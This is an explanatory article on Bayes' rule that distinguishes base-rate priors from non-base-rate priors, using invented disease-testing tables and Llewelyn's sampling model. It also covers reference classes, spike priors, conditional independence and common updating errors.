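# Base-rate priors in Bayesian inference: universal sets, reference classes and priors that are not base rates

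## Priors, base rates and the sets they are counted in

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis in light of new evidence. It starts from the prior probability, or "prior", which is the probability of the hypothesis before the new evidence is used. People often use a base rate, the proportion of cases in some set that have the property in question, as the prior. For example, a doctor interpreting a positive test result might start from the fraction of the population who have the disease.

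Many writers treat "prior" and "base rate" as synonyms. LSE's *The Base Rate Fallacy*, a chapter of course notes, uses "prior probability" and "base rate" for the same quantity throughout. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, objects that "Priors need not equal base rates", because a prior reflects everything a person knew before the new evidence arrived, and much of that knowledge never came from a count. Both usages make sense in some cases.

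### One table of counts

Suppose a town's health service tests all 20,000 inhabitants for a disease. (The numbers are invented.) Of the inhabitants, 200 have the disease, and the test is positive for 180 of them. It is also positive for 990 of the 19,800 who are well.

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No disease | 990 | 18,810 | 19,800 |
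| Total | 1,170 | 18,830 | 20,000 |

Every quantity in Bayes' rule is a ratio of these counts. The hypothesis is that a particular inhabitant has the disease, and the evidence is that inhabitant's positive test. The prior is 200/20,000, or 1%. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. It is 180/200, or 90%, for people with the disease and 990/19,800, or 5%, for people without it. The posterior, the probability of disease given the positive test, is 180/1,170, or 15.4%.

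That last number required no formula, since 180 of the 1,170 people with a positive test are ill. Llewelyn (2025), in *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication*, makes the same point with a drug trial in which each of 100 patients took both the treatment and the control. If 58 of them had higher blood pressure on the control, a doctor who knows nothing else about a participant can estimate the probability that they did better on the treatment as about 0.58, directly from the frequency, without a prior or likelihoods.

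The 90% and the 15.4% are easy to confuse. Both have the same 180 people in the numerator, but their denominators differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives a real example using deaths in the United States in 2000. About 1.36 million people aged 75 or over died that year, out of 16.6 million people of that age, and deaths at all ages came to 2.4 million. People aged 75 or over therefore accounted for 57% of all deaths, though only 8.2% of that age group died.

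### Bayes' rule, twice

Bayes' rule is unnecessary when the whole table is available, but usually it isn't. A manufacturer may know how often the test is positive in people with and without the disease, and a survey may put the disease's prevalence at 1%, but nobody has checked what fraction of the people who test positive are ill. Bayes' rule calculates that fraction from the other three figures.

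Write H for "has the disease", ¬H for "does not", and E for "tests positive". P(H|E) means the probability of H given E. From the table,

P(H|E) = 180 / 1,170.

If we divide the top and the bottom by 20,000, the top becomes 180/20,000, the share of the town that is both ill and positive. This equals (200/20,000) × (180/200), since the 200s cancel. The first fraction is the prior and the second is the likelihood, so the top is P(H) × P(E|H), or 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.

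The bottom is the share of the town that tests positive, whether ill or not. The ill contribute the 0.009 already found. The well contribute (19,800/20,000) × (990/19,800), which is P(¬H) × P(E|¬H), or 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. Putting this together gives the probability form of the rule:

P(H|E) = P(H) P(E|H) / [P(H) P(E|H) + P(¬H) P(E|¬H)]

and in numbers 0.009 / 0.0585 = 0.154, as before.

The size of the town cancels out, so a town of 2,000 and a town of two million with the same proportions would have the same posterior. We can therefore apply Bayes' rule using only percentages, which is convenient but makes it easy to forget that they describe a particular set of people.

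The other form of the rule uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Among positive testers the chance of being well is 990/1,170. Divide 180/1,170 by that and the 1,170s cancel, which leaves 180/990. This fraction also splits into pieces:

180/990 = (200/19,800) × [(180/200) / (990/19,800)]

The part before the bracket is the prior odds, 1 to 99. The bracket holds the likelihood ratio, the likelihood if the person is ill divided by the likelihood if the person is well, here 90%/5% = 18. So:

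posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With these numbers, 1/99 × 18 = 2/11. Odds of 2 to 11 mean 2 chances in 13, and 2/13 is 15.4% again.

The odds form separates the prior odds from the strength of the evidence. A likelihood ratio of 18 is strong evidence, and the positive test has made disease about fifteen times as probable, but the person is still much more likely to be well than ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* distinguishes incremental evidence (how far the result moves the probability) from total evidence (the probability after the result). In its example, Joe is a random member of a population in which 3% use heroin, and he fails a drug test that catches 95% of users and clears 90% of non-users. The probability that he is a user rises more than sevenfold, to 22.7%.

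### The set for the sum and the set for the person

The 20,000 townspeople are the universal set of this calculation, the set of all the cases it counts. Statisticians also call it the sample space. The groups of 200, 19,800 and 1,170 people are all subsets of it, which is why the cancelling works when the fractions are combined.

A reference class is the set to which someone assigns a single case in order to find a frequency for it. To find a frequency for one inhabitant of a town, a doctor has to choose a set that the person belongs to, such as residents of the town, women of sixty or smokers. The universal set, by contrast, contains all the cases used in the calculation.

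A base rate is the proportion of a stated set that has some property. In this table, 1% of the town is ill, 5.85% of the town tests positive, and 15.4% of those who test positive are ill. These are all base rates, of different things in different sets. A textbook chapter, *Base Rates, Priors, and Bayes Rule*, defines a base rate as information "not conditioned on some other fact". That works while everyone has the same population in mind, but living in the town is also a fact about a person, and a different town would have a different rate. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), concludes more generally that probability is a "two-place notion", always the probability of one thing given another.

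Suppose we pick a resident at random from the town's register, with everyone equally likely to be chosen, and know nothing else about her. Her reference class is then all 20,000 residents, which is also the universal set, so 1% is both the base rate and the obvious prior for her. Textbook problems nearly always rely on this kind of random selection. The American in the mortality example and Joe are both "randomly chosen", and this justifies applying the population figure to each of them.

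When we learn something else about her, the reference class that supplies her prior can differ from the universal set of the calculation. Suppose she smokes, and 50 of the town's 1,000 smokers have the disease. Her prior as a smoker is 5%. Multiplying the odds of 5 to 95 by the likelihood ratio of 18 gives a posterior of 48.6%, about three times the earlier figure. But the ratio of 18 was calculated from the whole town, and it is too high for her if smoking itself causes false positives. A doctor could settle this by counting test results among only the 1,000 smokers, who would then be both the reference class and the universal set of a new calculation.

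Mandel describes the same difficulty for a real woman with a positive mammogram. If she has several traits that raise her risk, the rate for all forty-year-old women is too low a starting point, and if she has protective traits it is too high. The ideal sample would be people exactly like her, but no such sample exists. The dispute over how to choose among the imperfect classes goes back to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn.

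A person can also lie outside the universal set. In the LSE notes, Jamie tests positive on a pregnancy test that errs less than once in a million, but then turns out to have been born male. The error rate came from a population with no men in it, so it does not apply to Jamie, whose prior probability of pregnancy is zero.

Random choice also makes 1% hard to dispute as a prior. When the choice was not random, it is less clear whether a person must adopt the base rate as a prior or merely may. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, faulted a well-known review by the psychologist Jonathan Koehler for paying too little attention to that difference.

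### The same test in a clinic

People are rarely chosen at random for medical tests. They get tested because they feel ill or a doctor suspects something. The statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted by DeWitt (2010), points out that the standard calculation assumes the base rate holds for the people who get tested. He adds that this assumption is much easier to spot when the problem is presented as a group of people than as a string of probabilities.

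Suppose a specialist clinic uses the same test as the town, with the same rates of 90% and 5%. The clinic also has 20,000 patients, and 20% of them have the disease.

| | Town | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 4,000 |
| Of these, positive | 180 | 3,600 |
| People without the disease | 19,800 | 16,000 |
| Of these, positive | 990 | 800 |
| Prior odds | 1 to 99 | 1 to 4 |
| Posterior odds (× 18) | 2 to 11 | 9 to 2 |
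| Posterior probability | 180/1,170 = 15.4% | 3,600/4,400 = 81.8% |

A positive result on the same test is probably a false positive in the town but probably indicates disease in the clinic. Both figures are correct, each for the set it is based on.

This comparison assumes that the test's rates stay the same when the population changes, but they may well not. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Most diseases vary in degree and are diagnosed using a cut-off, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people close to that cut-off. The share of people near the cut-off differs between populations. Clinic patients who turn out not to have the disease often have something similar, so the false positive rate tends to be higher there. Sensitivity (the 90% figure) tends to be higher too. If the clinic's sensitivity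 were 95% and its false positive rate 10%, there would be 3,800 true positives and 1,600 false positives, and the posterior would be 70.4% instead of 81.8%.

A test's likelihood ratio can differ a lot between groups of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for heart disease whose likelihood ratio was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure. They also describe a hypothetical family doctor who has two published reports on a new test for bacterial infection. One report compared infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with people from the orthopaedic clinic, a very easy contrast, and found the test right 97% of the time in both groups. The other tested the general population and found 72% sensitivity with 8% false positives. In a practice where 10% of patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection,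 a positive result means a 78% chance of infection on the hospital figures and a 50% chance on the general ones. The doctor used the correct base rate for the practice both times, but the 78% is wrong because its likelihoods came from a different set of people.

### One number, two descriptions

A number is called a prior because of its role in a calculation and a base rate because it comes from a count, so it can be both, only one, or neither.

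For a random townsperson, 1% is both the base rate and the prior. For a clinic patient, 1% is still the town's base rate, but it would be a poor prior. A prior also need not come from a count. The University of East Anglia course text *Making Decisions* gives the example of a disease that affects 4 in 1,000 people and a test that is positive for 99% of people who have the disease and 0.5% of those who don't. A random person who tests positive has a 44% probability of having the disease. The text then considers a patient whose doctor already thinks there is a 5% chance of the disease. The 5% is the doctor's opinion rather than a counted frequency, but it enters the formula exactly as a base rate would, and a positive result gives a posterior of 91%.

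The course text checks the 91% answer by generating 100,000 imaginary people, 5,000 of them ill, which yields 4,950 true positives and 475 false ones. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't support the 5% prior, which the programmer chose. Any prior can be expressed as a proportion of imaginary people, so a table of such counts doesn't show that the prior was a base rate. The 91% is a posterior probability, not a count of real people, and it becomes a prior only if the patient takes another test.

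The town's own 15.4% is harder to classify because it comes from a real count, 180 people out of 1,170. If everyone who tested positive takes a second test, it becomes their prior. But the likelihoods for the second test may still come from the whole town, in which case the prior and the likelihoods are based on different sets. Llewelyn (2017), in *Replacing P values with frequentist posterior probabilities*, calls such a prior "non-base-rate", however carefully someone counted it, because it was not counted in the universal set.

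## How to tell whether a prior is a base rate

Llewelyn, a physician in the mathematics department at Aberystwyth University, distinguished base-rate priors from non-base-rate priors while working on a sampling problem. In this problem, an unknown proportion of a population is bilingual. A researcher draws 99 records at random, finds that 50 belong to bilingual people, and wants to know how probable each possible true proportion is.

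### Llewelyn's definition

Llewelyn starts by listing the candidates for the true proportion, which are 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. Each candidate can be pictured as a box holding a very large number of record cards, with the matching proportion belonging to bilinguals, so 43% of the cards in the 43% box are theirs. The prior probability of a candidate, f(p), is its box's share of all the cards, which is 1/100 because all hundred boxes hold the same number.

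The sample result has a prior too. A draw of 99 records can contain from 0 to 99 bilinguals, so there are 100 possible results. Llewelyn writes f(X) for the probability of one of these results before anyone knows which box the records come from. This probability is also 1/100.

A likelihood is the share of repeated draws from a single box that give the observed result. Someone who repeatedly draws 99 cards will get exactly 50 bilinguals about 2.6% of the time from the 43% box and about 1.9% of the time from the 59% box. If those two boxes were the only candidates and had equal priors, the 43% box would have a posterior of 0.02595 / (0.02595 + 0.01869), or 58%.

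The universal set U contains every candidate and every possible result. Llewelyn points out that f(p) and f(X) are short for f(p|U) and f(X|U). Both are base rates because they are conditional on U alone. In the earlier example, U is the town's 20,000 residents.

The definition doesn't require the boxes to be the same size, although Llewelyn also argues that they must be. Llewelyn's own paper has an example with unequal groups, in which 7.3% of a country belongs to a sub-population that is 48% bilingual. The prior probability that a randomly chosen citizen comes from that sub-population is 7.3%, which is also a base rate, with the whole country as U. Llewelyn (2019), in *Replacing P-values with frequentist posterior probabilities of replication*, explains when each kind of set is right, using regions that differ in how many people carry a genetic marker. An epidemiologist who wants to know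 which region a sample came from needs the sizes of the regions. According to Llewelyn, a scientist who wants to know what the same study would find if it ran for much longer doesn't need the sizes and should treat the boxes as equal. So the same candidate proportion can have two different base rates, depending on the question.

### A posterior carried forward

Now suppose the researcher draws the 99 records in two batches, and finds 22 bilinguals among the first 46 and 28 among the other 53. After the first batch, every box has a posterior probability, which can serve as the prior for the second batch. Llewelyn calls this a non-base-rate prior. It is conditional on both U and the first result, which is only a part of U. The second result is not a subset of the first, since the event of drawing 22 bilinguals in 46 doesn't contain the event of drawing 28 in 53.

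A second test in the town illustrates the subset condition. If the town's 15.4% is the prior for that test, it describes only the residents who tested positive the first time. If the second test's false positive rate comes from all 19,800 healthy residents, the prior leaves out most of them, because 18,810 tested negative the first time.

The calculation can still be correct. The two batches of records give the same final curve as a single sample of 50 in 99, and in general the method works when the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Llewelyn says in the 2019 paper that the label makes no difference to the result. Someone who starts with 9 in 12 and then observes 21 in 37 gets the curve for 30 in 49, whether or not she thinks of her starting point as a base rate. The label is useful because it marks where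 the calculation relies on conditional independence, which a direct count of the whole table doesn't need.

### Opinions as imagined studies

In statistics, Bayesian priors usually come from judgement. A team planning a drug trial, for example, draws on earlier trials and its own experience to judge how probable each possible effect is. Llewelyn (2024), in *Comparing statistical likelihoods with diagnostic probabilities based on directly observed proportions*, describes this as a thought experiment. The team imagines a study result, and its prior is the posterior it would have reached if it had started from U and seen that result.

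For example, a doctor might think that a treatment helps about three-quarters of patients, and hold this view about as firmly as if she had watched it help 9 out of 12. Her prior is then the curve of probabilities she would get by starting from equal priors and seeing those 12 results. If the trial then finds that the treatment helped 21 of 37 patients (57%), her most probable value becomes 30 out of 49, or 61%. The 49 patients are the 37 in the trial plus the 12 that represent her background knowledge.

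This helps show how much weight an opinion carries, and why such a prior is not a base rate, since it already contains something like evidence. But Llewelyn also argues in the 2025 paper that the real result is not a subset of the imagined one, and that this subset relation is "an essential condition for Bayes' rule". That is too strong, because we can always make a larger universal set whose members are pairs of results, one for each study. The first result then picks out some of the pairs, and Bayes' rule applies within them. The doctor's 12 patients are still imaginary in this larger set.

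### Three questions to ask of a prior

Following Llewelyn's definition, a prior is a base-rate prior if it meets three conditions. The number describes a proportion of some set, it assumes nothing beyond membership of that set, and the likelihoods come from the same set.

| Prior | Set it is a proportion of | What else it assumes | Likelihoods from the same set? | Base-rate prior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
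| The town's 1%, for a random resident | All 20,000 residents | Nothing | Yes, if the test's rates come from the town | Yes |
| The 15.4%, used for a second test | The 1,170 residents with a positive first test | The first result | No, if the second test's rates come from the whole town | No |
| A doctor's opinion that a patient has a 5% chance of disease | None that anyone can name | The doctor's knowledge of the patient | No | No |
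| 50:50, because nothing favours either side | None | That neither side is favoured | No | No |
| The town's 1%, used for someone on an island | The town, which the islander doesn't belong to | That the island resembles the town | Only if the test's rates also come from the town | Not for the islander |
| The size of a drug's effect, given that it works | Usually none | That the drug works | No | No |

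Even disease prevalence, the easy case, isn't always a base-rate prior. The family doctor in the Usher-Smith example had the right prevalence for the practice, 10%, but took the test's error rates from a hospital study. The 10% was still a base rate of the practice, but it wasn't a base-rate prior in that calculation, because whether a prior counts as one depends on the likelihoods as well.

**Expert opinion.** An expert's opinion is sometimes a rough count. If a doctor says 5% because she remembers about 20 cases among 400 similar patients, she is estimating a base rate from memory, and someone could check it against the clinic's records. If she says 5% because the patient looks unwell in a way she can't describe, there is nothing to check it against. The number may still be good, and a doctor with a record of accurate judgements deserves some trust.

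A 50:50 prior is sometimes a real base rate. Suppose a company tests its product on 100 people with the disease and 100 without, and gets 90 true positives and 5 false positives. The prior for a random participant is 50%, because half of them are ill, and a positive result means a 94.7% chance of disease. This is a correct base-rate calculation for the company's volunteers. Leaving the prior out of Bayes' rule has the same effect as setting the prior odds to 1, so anyone who reads a likelihood ratio of 18 as odds of 18 to 1 is treating the patient as one of those volunteers. For a random resident of the town, a positive result means a 15.4% chance of disease.

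A bigger difficulty is that nobody counted Llewelyn's boxes either, since they are part of a model. If equal imaginary boxes are enough to make 1/100 a base rate, a juror could imagine two equal boxes marked "guilty" and "innocent" and call 50% a base rate. Llewelyn would have to reply that his boxes stand for the possible results of continuing the same random sampling, while the juror's boxes stand for nothing. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that "conditional only on U" isn't a sufficient test when somebody made up U for the occasion. It also helps to ask whether anyone counted the set, or whether a known procedure such as a random draw produced it.

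If the island's doctor takes both the prevalence and the test's error rates from the town, the calculation is consistent and its answer of 15.4% is true of the town. The weak point is applying that answer to an islander, a step that doesn't appear in the formula. If the doctor takes the prevalence from the town but measures the error rates on the island, the calculation mixes two populations and its answer may not be true of either.

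### Priors on the size of an effect

The prior in the last row of the table is used to calculate a likelihood. For example, the hypothesis that a drug changes blood pressure doesn't specify the size of the change, so it doesn't give a definite probability for any particular trial result. To get one, a statistician has to say how probable each size of effect is if the hypothesis is true, calculate the probability of the result for each size, and take the weighted average. The weights are a prior conditional on the hypothesis, so they cover only the part of U in which the drug changes blood pressure.

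Researchers often choose these weights from a list of options. According to *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*, the statistics program JASP lets a user testing a difference between two averages pick one of three bell-like curves and set its centre and width. The weights can also come from data. Verhagen and Wagenmakers proposed using the posterior for the effect's size from an original study as the prior for a replication. That prior rests on observations, but it is a posterior carried forward, so it still isn't a base rate.

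The best-known prior of this kind comes from the Cambridge scientist Harold Jeffreys. The statistician Stephen Senn, in *Double Jeopardy?*, traces it to a problem that the philosopher C. D. Broad raised in 1918. An urn holds n counters, and every possible number of white ones is equally probable. If the first m counters drawn are all white, the probability that the next one is white is (m+1)/(m+2), but the probability that all n are white is only (m+1)/(n+1).

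The probability that the next case fits a general law can be very different from the probability that the law holds in every case. If there are a million animals with feathers, and the 1,000 examined so far all have beaks, the next one has a 99.9% probability of having a beak. The probability that all million have beaks is about 0.1%. Jeffreys thought this was absurd, since nobody doubts the general law that much, and on this reasoning no amount of ordinary observation could establish a scientific law. Senn quotes a passage from *The Economist* that confuses the two probabilities, in which a newborn who sees a series of sunrises becomes nearly certain that the sun will *always* rise.

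Jeffreys's solution was to give half of the prior probability to the simple law and spread the other half evenly over the alternatives. With a million feathered animals, the law "all have beaks" gets 50%, and each of the other million possible totals gets 0.00005%. Once 1,000 animals have been observed, all with beaks, the probability of the law is about 99.9%. With the earlier prior, the same observations gave it a probability of one in a thousand, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

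In statistical testing the simple law is usually the null hypothesis, such as that a drug has exactly zero effect. Statisticians call the 50% prior probability on zero a "lump" or "spike". Senn points out that this prior is far from neutral about the possible values, even though it gives the two hypotheses equal probability. It puts half of the probability on zero and spreads the other half over infinitely many other values.

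A simplified example shows how much this can matter. A trial finds an average fall in blood pressure of 2 mmHg, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in such an average) of 1 mmHg. If every true effect between −10 and +10 mmHg is equally probable beforehand, the probability that the true effect is zero or less is 2.3%. If instead half of the prior is on exactly zero and the other half is spread evenly from −10 to +10, the likelihood of the result is 0.054 at zero and 0.05 on average over the spread, so the probability of zero effect is 0.054/0.104, or 52%.

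If we spread the other half only from −5 to +5, the average likelihood doubles to 0.1 and the probability of zero effect falls to 35%. The conclusion changes from "probably no effect" to "probably some effect", although the trial and the 50% lump are the same. We changed only our assumption about how big the effect would be if there were one, and for a new drug that assumption may well not come from a count of anything.

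Senn adds that anyone who uses a lump should then accept whichever hypothesis comes out more probable. Jeffreys held that we should put the preference for a simple law into the prior because "we believe that it is quite likely to be true". Demanding 95% certainty before we give up the null hypothesis would count that preference twice, which is the "double jeopardy" of Senn's title.

Statisticians disagree about when to put a lump of prior probability on the null value. *Why significance testers should reject the argument to redefine statistical significance* (2021) criticises arguments that make this lump 50%, or in one case 90%, and cites Casella and Berger, who wrote in 1987 that the resulting posterior probabilities of the null are "much too big". In the comments on Senn's article, the pharmacologist David Colquhoun defends the lump. He wants to rule out that a drug and a placebo are identical,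 as they are when the "drug" is a homeopathic pill diluted until nothing is left. Senn replied that neither the lump nor the even spread is right for most practical cases. Colquhoun's example seems convincing to me for homeopathy, but much less so for a drug with a known chemical action, where an effect of exactly zero would be a strange coincidence.

### Jaynes's objection

The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave the strongest reason to doubt that base-rate priors are a special kind of prior at all. In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, Jaynes writes Bayes' rule with an extra letter:

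P(H|DX) = P(H|X) P(D|HX) / P(D|X)

H is the hypothesis, D is the data under consideration, and X is everything else the reasoner knows. Jaynes imagines the reasoner as a robot whose X includes all its experience since it left the factory. For this robot there is "no such thing as an 'absolute' probability", because every probability is conditional on at least X. A prior is a probability conditional on X alone. "Prior" doesn't mean "earlier in time", and we choose how to divide what we know into "data" and "prior information".

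This applies to the town's 1% too. We believe it because we believe that the register is complete, that the health service diagnosed people correctly and that the resident was chosen fairly, none of which appears in the fraction 200/20,000. Background knowledge also determines which possibilities go into U. Someone who reads a report of psychokinesis (moving objects by thought) and suspects cheating will include fraud in the list of explanations, but a believer may not, so the two can start with different universal sets before assigning any probabilities.

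Llewelyn can accept all of this. The notation f(p|U) already makes the prior conditional on something, and Llewelyn claims only that some priors are conditional on U alone while others are also conditional on something narrower. Whether a prior is a base rate then depends on the choice of U, so we should be able to turn a non-base-rate prior back into a base rate by choosing a new U.

Suppose 1,200 of the town's residents have a persistent cough, and 120 of them have the disease. The prior for a resident with a cough is then 10%. This is not a base rate relative to the whole town, because it is also conditional on the cough. If we combine it with the test's town-wide true positive rate of 90% and false positive rate of 5%, a positive result multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 18. The posterior odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 66.7%.

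Now let the 1,200 people with a cough be the universal set, and recount the test results among them only:

| Residents with a cough | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| No disease | 108 | 972 | 1,080 |
| Total | 222 | 978 | 1,200 |

The prior is still 120/1,200, or 10%, but it is now a base rate. The likelihoods are now 95% and 10%, so the posterior is 114/222, or 51.4%. The earlier 66.7% was wrong for these people because whatever causes a cough in healthy residents also causes some false positives. If the cough had made no difference to the test's error rates, the two calculations would have agreed.

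So the reply works, but only if we also recount the likelihoods. If we renamed the set but kept the old 90% and 5%, the prior would look like a base rate and the error would remain.

Jaynes's notation also helps here because X appears in every term of the formula. The likelihood is P(D|HX), so it must be conditional on the same background information as the prior. The 66.7% came from a prior conditional on the cough and likelihoods that weren't, a mistake that is visible in the formula when it is written Jaynes's way. Llewelyn's third requirement, that the likelihoods come from the same set, follows from the ordinary rules of probability.

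Recounting has a limit, because the doctor's 5% is conditional on everything she noticed about one patient, and no group of patients matches on all of it. Even a recount that adds only the cough depends on just 120 ill people, and adding age and smoking would leave a handful. People therefore often have to keep the non-base-rate prior and judge whether the extra information affects the likelihoods.

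### How much of this is common ground

The terminology is Llewelyn's own. The 2017 paper uses "base-rate" and "non-base-rate" for priors, and in 2019 these became mainly "marginal" and "non-marginal". The later terms are closer to ordinary usage, since statisticians call a probability marginal when it isn't conditional on any other quantity in the model. The universal set has changed as well. In 2017 it contained the possible true values and results of a particular kind of sampling, in Llewelyn's 2024 paper it was the set of all rational numbers, and in 2025 it became the "sample space". The 2017 version is the easiest to apply, because it is clear what a share of the cards in a box means but much less clear what share of all rational numbers a particular number could have.

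The underlying idea is much older and more widely shared. Few Bayesians would dispute that the posterior from one analysis can be the prior for the next, or that a prior and its likelihoods have to describe the same situation. The statistician Ronald Fisher drew the distinction more sharply decades earlier. According to *Statistics, Foundations of*, he accepted Bayesian inference only where the priors were grounded in observed frequencies, and he meant his own methods, such as significance tests, to replace it everywhere else. Jaynes thought that priors without such grounding were legitimate, provided that the information behind them was specified as carefully as the hypothesis.

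## Using each kind of prior in Bayes' rule

When the prior is a base rate, Bayes' rule works in its ordinary form. When the prior already contains some evidence, the rule still works, but that evidence has to appear as a condition in every term. Call the old evidence E1 and the new evidence E2. Then

P(H|E1,E2) = P(H|E1) × P(E2|H,E1) / P(E2|E1)

The comma means "and", so the left side is the probability of the hypothesis given both pieces of evidence.

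### A symptom, then a test

Suppose the town's health service also records a symptom that 160 of the 200 ill residents and 1,980 of the 19,800 others have. Of the 2,140 people with the symptom, 160 are ill, so the symptom raises the probability of disease from 1% to 7.5%, and 7.5% becomes the prior for the test.

Suppose also that the test is as accurate for people with the symptom as for everyone else, so it is positive for 90% of those who are ill and 5% of those who are well:

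| Residents with the symptom | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| No disease | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 243 | 1,897 | 2,140 |

Of the 243 people with both the symptom and a positive test, 144 are ill, or 59.3%.

The longer rule comes from dividing the top and bottom of 144/243 by 2,140, the number of people with the symptom. The top becomes 144/2,140, which equals (160/2,140) × (144/160). The first fraction in this product is P(H|E1), the prior given the symptom. The second is P(E2|H,E1), the share of ill people with the symptom who test positive. The bottom becomes 243/2,140, or 11.4%, which is P(E2|E1), the share of everyone with the symptom who tests positive. The calculation doesn't include residents without the symptom.

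The odds form is shorter. The odds of disease given the symptom are 160 to 1,980, or 8 to 99. Multiplying by the test's likelihood ratio of 18 gives 144 to 99, which is again a probability of 59.3%. We could also start from the town's odds of 1 to 99 and multiply by 8 for the symptom (80% of ill people have it, and 10% of well people do) and by 18 for the test, in either order. This is sequential updating, in which each posterior becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

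### Conditional independence

The 59.3% depends on the assumption that the symptom doesn't affect the test's error rates. If the test instead gives a false positive for 15% of the healthy people who have the symptom, perhaps because a harmless condition causes both the symptom and the false positives, then 297 of those 1,980 people test positive instead of 99. The probability of disease is then 144/441, or 32.7%.

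The original table for the town doesn't show which answer is right. If the other 17,820 healthy residents have a false positive rate of 3.9%, they contribute 693 false positives, and 297 + 693 is the same 990 as before, so the overall false positive rate is still 5%. To tell the two versions of the town apart, someone has to look at the symptom and the test result together in people whose disease status is known.

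The 59.3% figure assumes conditional independence, which here means that once we know whether a person is ill, knowing whether they have the symptom doesn't help predict their test result. The symptom and the test result are not independent in the ordinary sense. In the first version of the town, 11.4% of people with the symptom test positive, compared with 5.85% of all residents. This difference arises entirely because the disease makes both the symptom and a positive test more likely.

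Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, illustrate the difference with the example of Carol and her dog. Carol is home 20% of the time before 6 pm and 60% after. Her dog barks 10% of the time when she is home and 60% when she is out. The dog therefore barks less in the evening, but the time and the barking are conditionally independent: if an observer already knows whether Carol is home, the time gives no further information about the barking. An observer who doesn't know can therefore combine the time and the barking as separate clues to whether she is home.

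Llewelyn's card draws meet this condition because each draw from a box is random and unaffected by the others. Two tests on the same patient often don't meet it. Usher-Smith and colleagues mention that kidney failure and high blood pressure in the lungs can also raise B type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure. A patient whose kidney failure caused a false positive on Monday will probably get another on Tuesday.

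Repeating the town's test on the 1,170 people who tested positive shows the effect. If the errors are independent, the second test is positive for about 162 of the 180 ill people and 50 of the 990 healthy ones, so the probability of disease for someone who tests positive twice rises from 15.4% to 77%. If half of the healthy people have a lasting cause for their false positive, at least 495 test positive again and the probability is at most 25%. If the second test always repeats the first result, it adds no information and the probability stays at 15.4%.

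Medicine often uses tests in sequence. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, cite a count in which 16 of 22 diagnostic pathways in published health technology assessments contained more than one test. Studies often evaluate each test alone, which leaves the dependence between them unknown. The simplest approach is then to assume conditional independence, which Fanshawe and colleagues call a strong assumption. Dependence can also help. If two tests tend to miss different patients, calling someone positive when either test is positive catches more of the ill than independence would predict.

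### A probability of 1.15

A common mistake is to put the prior given the symptom into the ordinary formula and leave the rest unchanged. The numerator is then correct, at 0.0748 × 0.9 = 0.0673. But the denominator is still 5.85%, the rate of positive tests in the whole town, when it should be 11.4%, the rate among people with the symptom. The result is 0.0673/0.0585 = 1.15, which cannot be a probability because it exceeds 1.

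This mistake is easy to notice only when the result exceeds 100%, which in this town requires a prior above 6.5%. With a 5% prior, it gives 77%, which looks reasonable, although the right answer is 49%.

A better check is to calculate the probability of being well in the same way. For someone with the symptom, this gives 0.925 × 0.05 / 0.0585, or 0.79. The two probabilities add up to 1.94 instead of 1. With the 5% prior they add up to 1.58, so this check also reveals the mistake there. The odds form avoids the problem because it doesn't use the overall rate of positive tests.

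### Counting the symptom twice

Suppose a doctor starts with the 7.5% and then also applies the symptom's likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying the odds of 8 to 99 by 8 again gives 64 to 99, or 39%, before any test. A positive test would then raise this to 92%, instead of 59.3%.

The arithmetic gives no sign that 39% is wrong, since 39% is a valid probability and adds up to 100% with the 61% probability of being well. Checking the counts exposes the error, because 160 ill people out of 2,140 is about 7.5%. When the prior is an opinion, there are no counts to check. A doctor who says "about 10%" after talking to a patient has probably already allowed for the cough. If she then enters the cough into a risk calculator with 10% as the starting point, she counts it twice, and nobody else can tell unless she says what the 10% included.

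People can also count the base rate twice. Suppose one report gives a resident with the symptom a 7.5% chance of disease, and another gives a resident with a positive test a 15.4% chance. Both figures already include the town's 1% base rate. Multiplying the two odds, 8/99 × 18/99, gives odds equivalent to a probability of 1.4%. That is lower than either report's figure, even though the symptom and the positive test are both evidence of disease.

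Salinas and Stanford derive the correct way to combine two such reports. If the evidence is conditionally independent,

odds given both = odds given E1 × odds given E2 / prior odds

Multiplying two posterior odds counts the base rate twice, and dividing by the prior odds removes the extra copy. Here, 8/99 × 18/99 divided by 1/99 gives odds of 144/99, or a probability of 59.3%. For Carol, the prior probability of being home is 40%. It rises to 60% if the time is after 6 pm, and also to 60% if the dog is silent. Combining the two clues in the same way gives 77%.

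### Numbers from two populations

The remaining mistake, seen in the earlier cough example, is to combine a prior from one group of people with likelihoods from another. In the version of the town where false positives are more common among people with the symptom, a doctor who combines the 7.5% prior with the town-wide rates of 90% and 5% gets 59.3%, when the true figure is 32.7%. Checking that the probabilities add up to 1 and that no evidence was counted twice would not reveal this error.

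A clinic can partly check its prior and likelihoods without knowing who is ill, by comparing the share of positive tests they imply with the actual share. If the two are far apart, the prior or the likelihoods must be wrong for its patients. The doctor's figures imply that 11.4% of people with the symptom will test positive, but in this version of the town 20.6% do (441 out of 2,140). A match is weaker evidence that both the prior and the likelihoods are right, because two errors can cancel.

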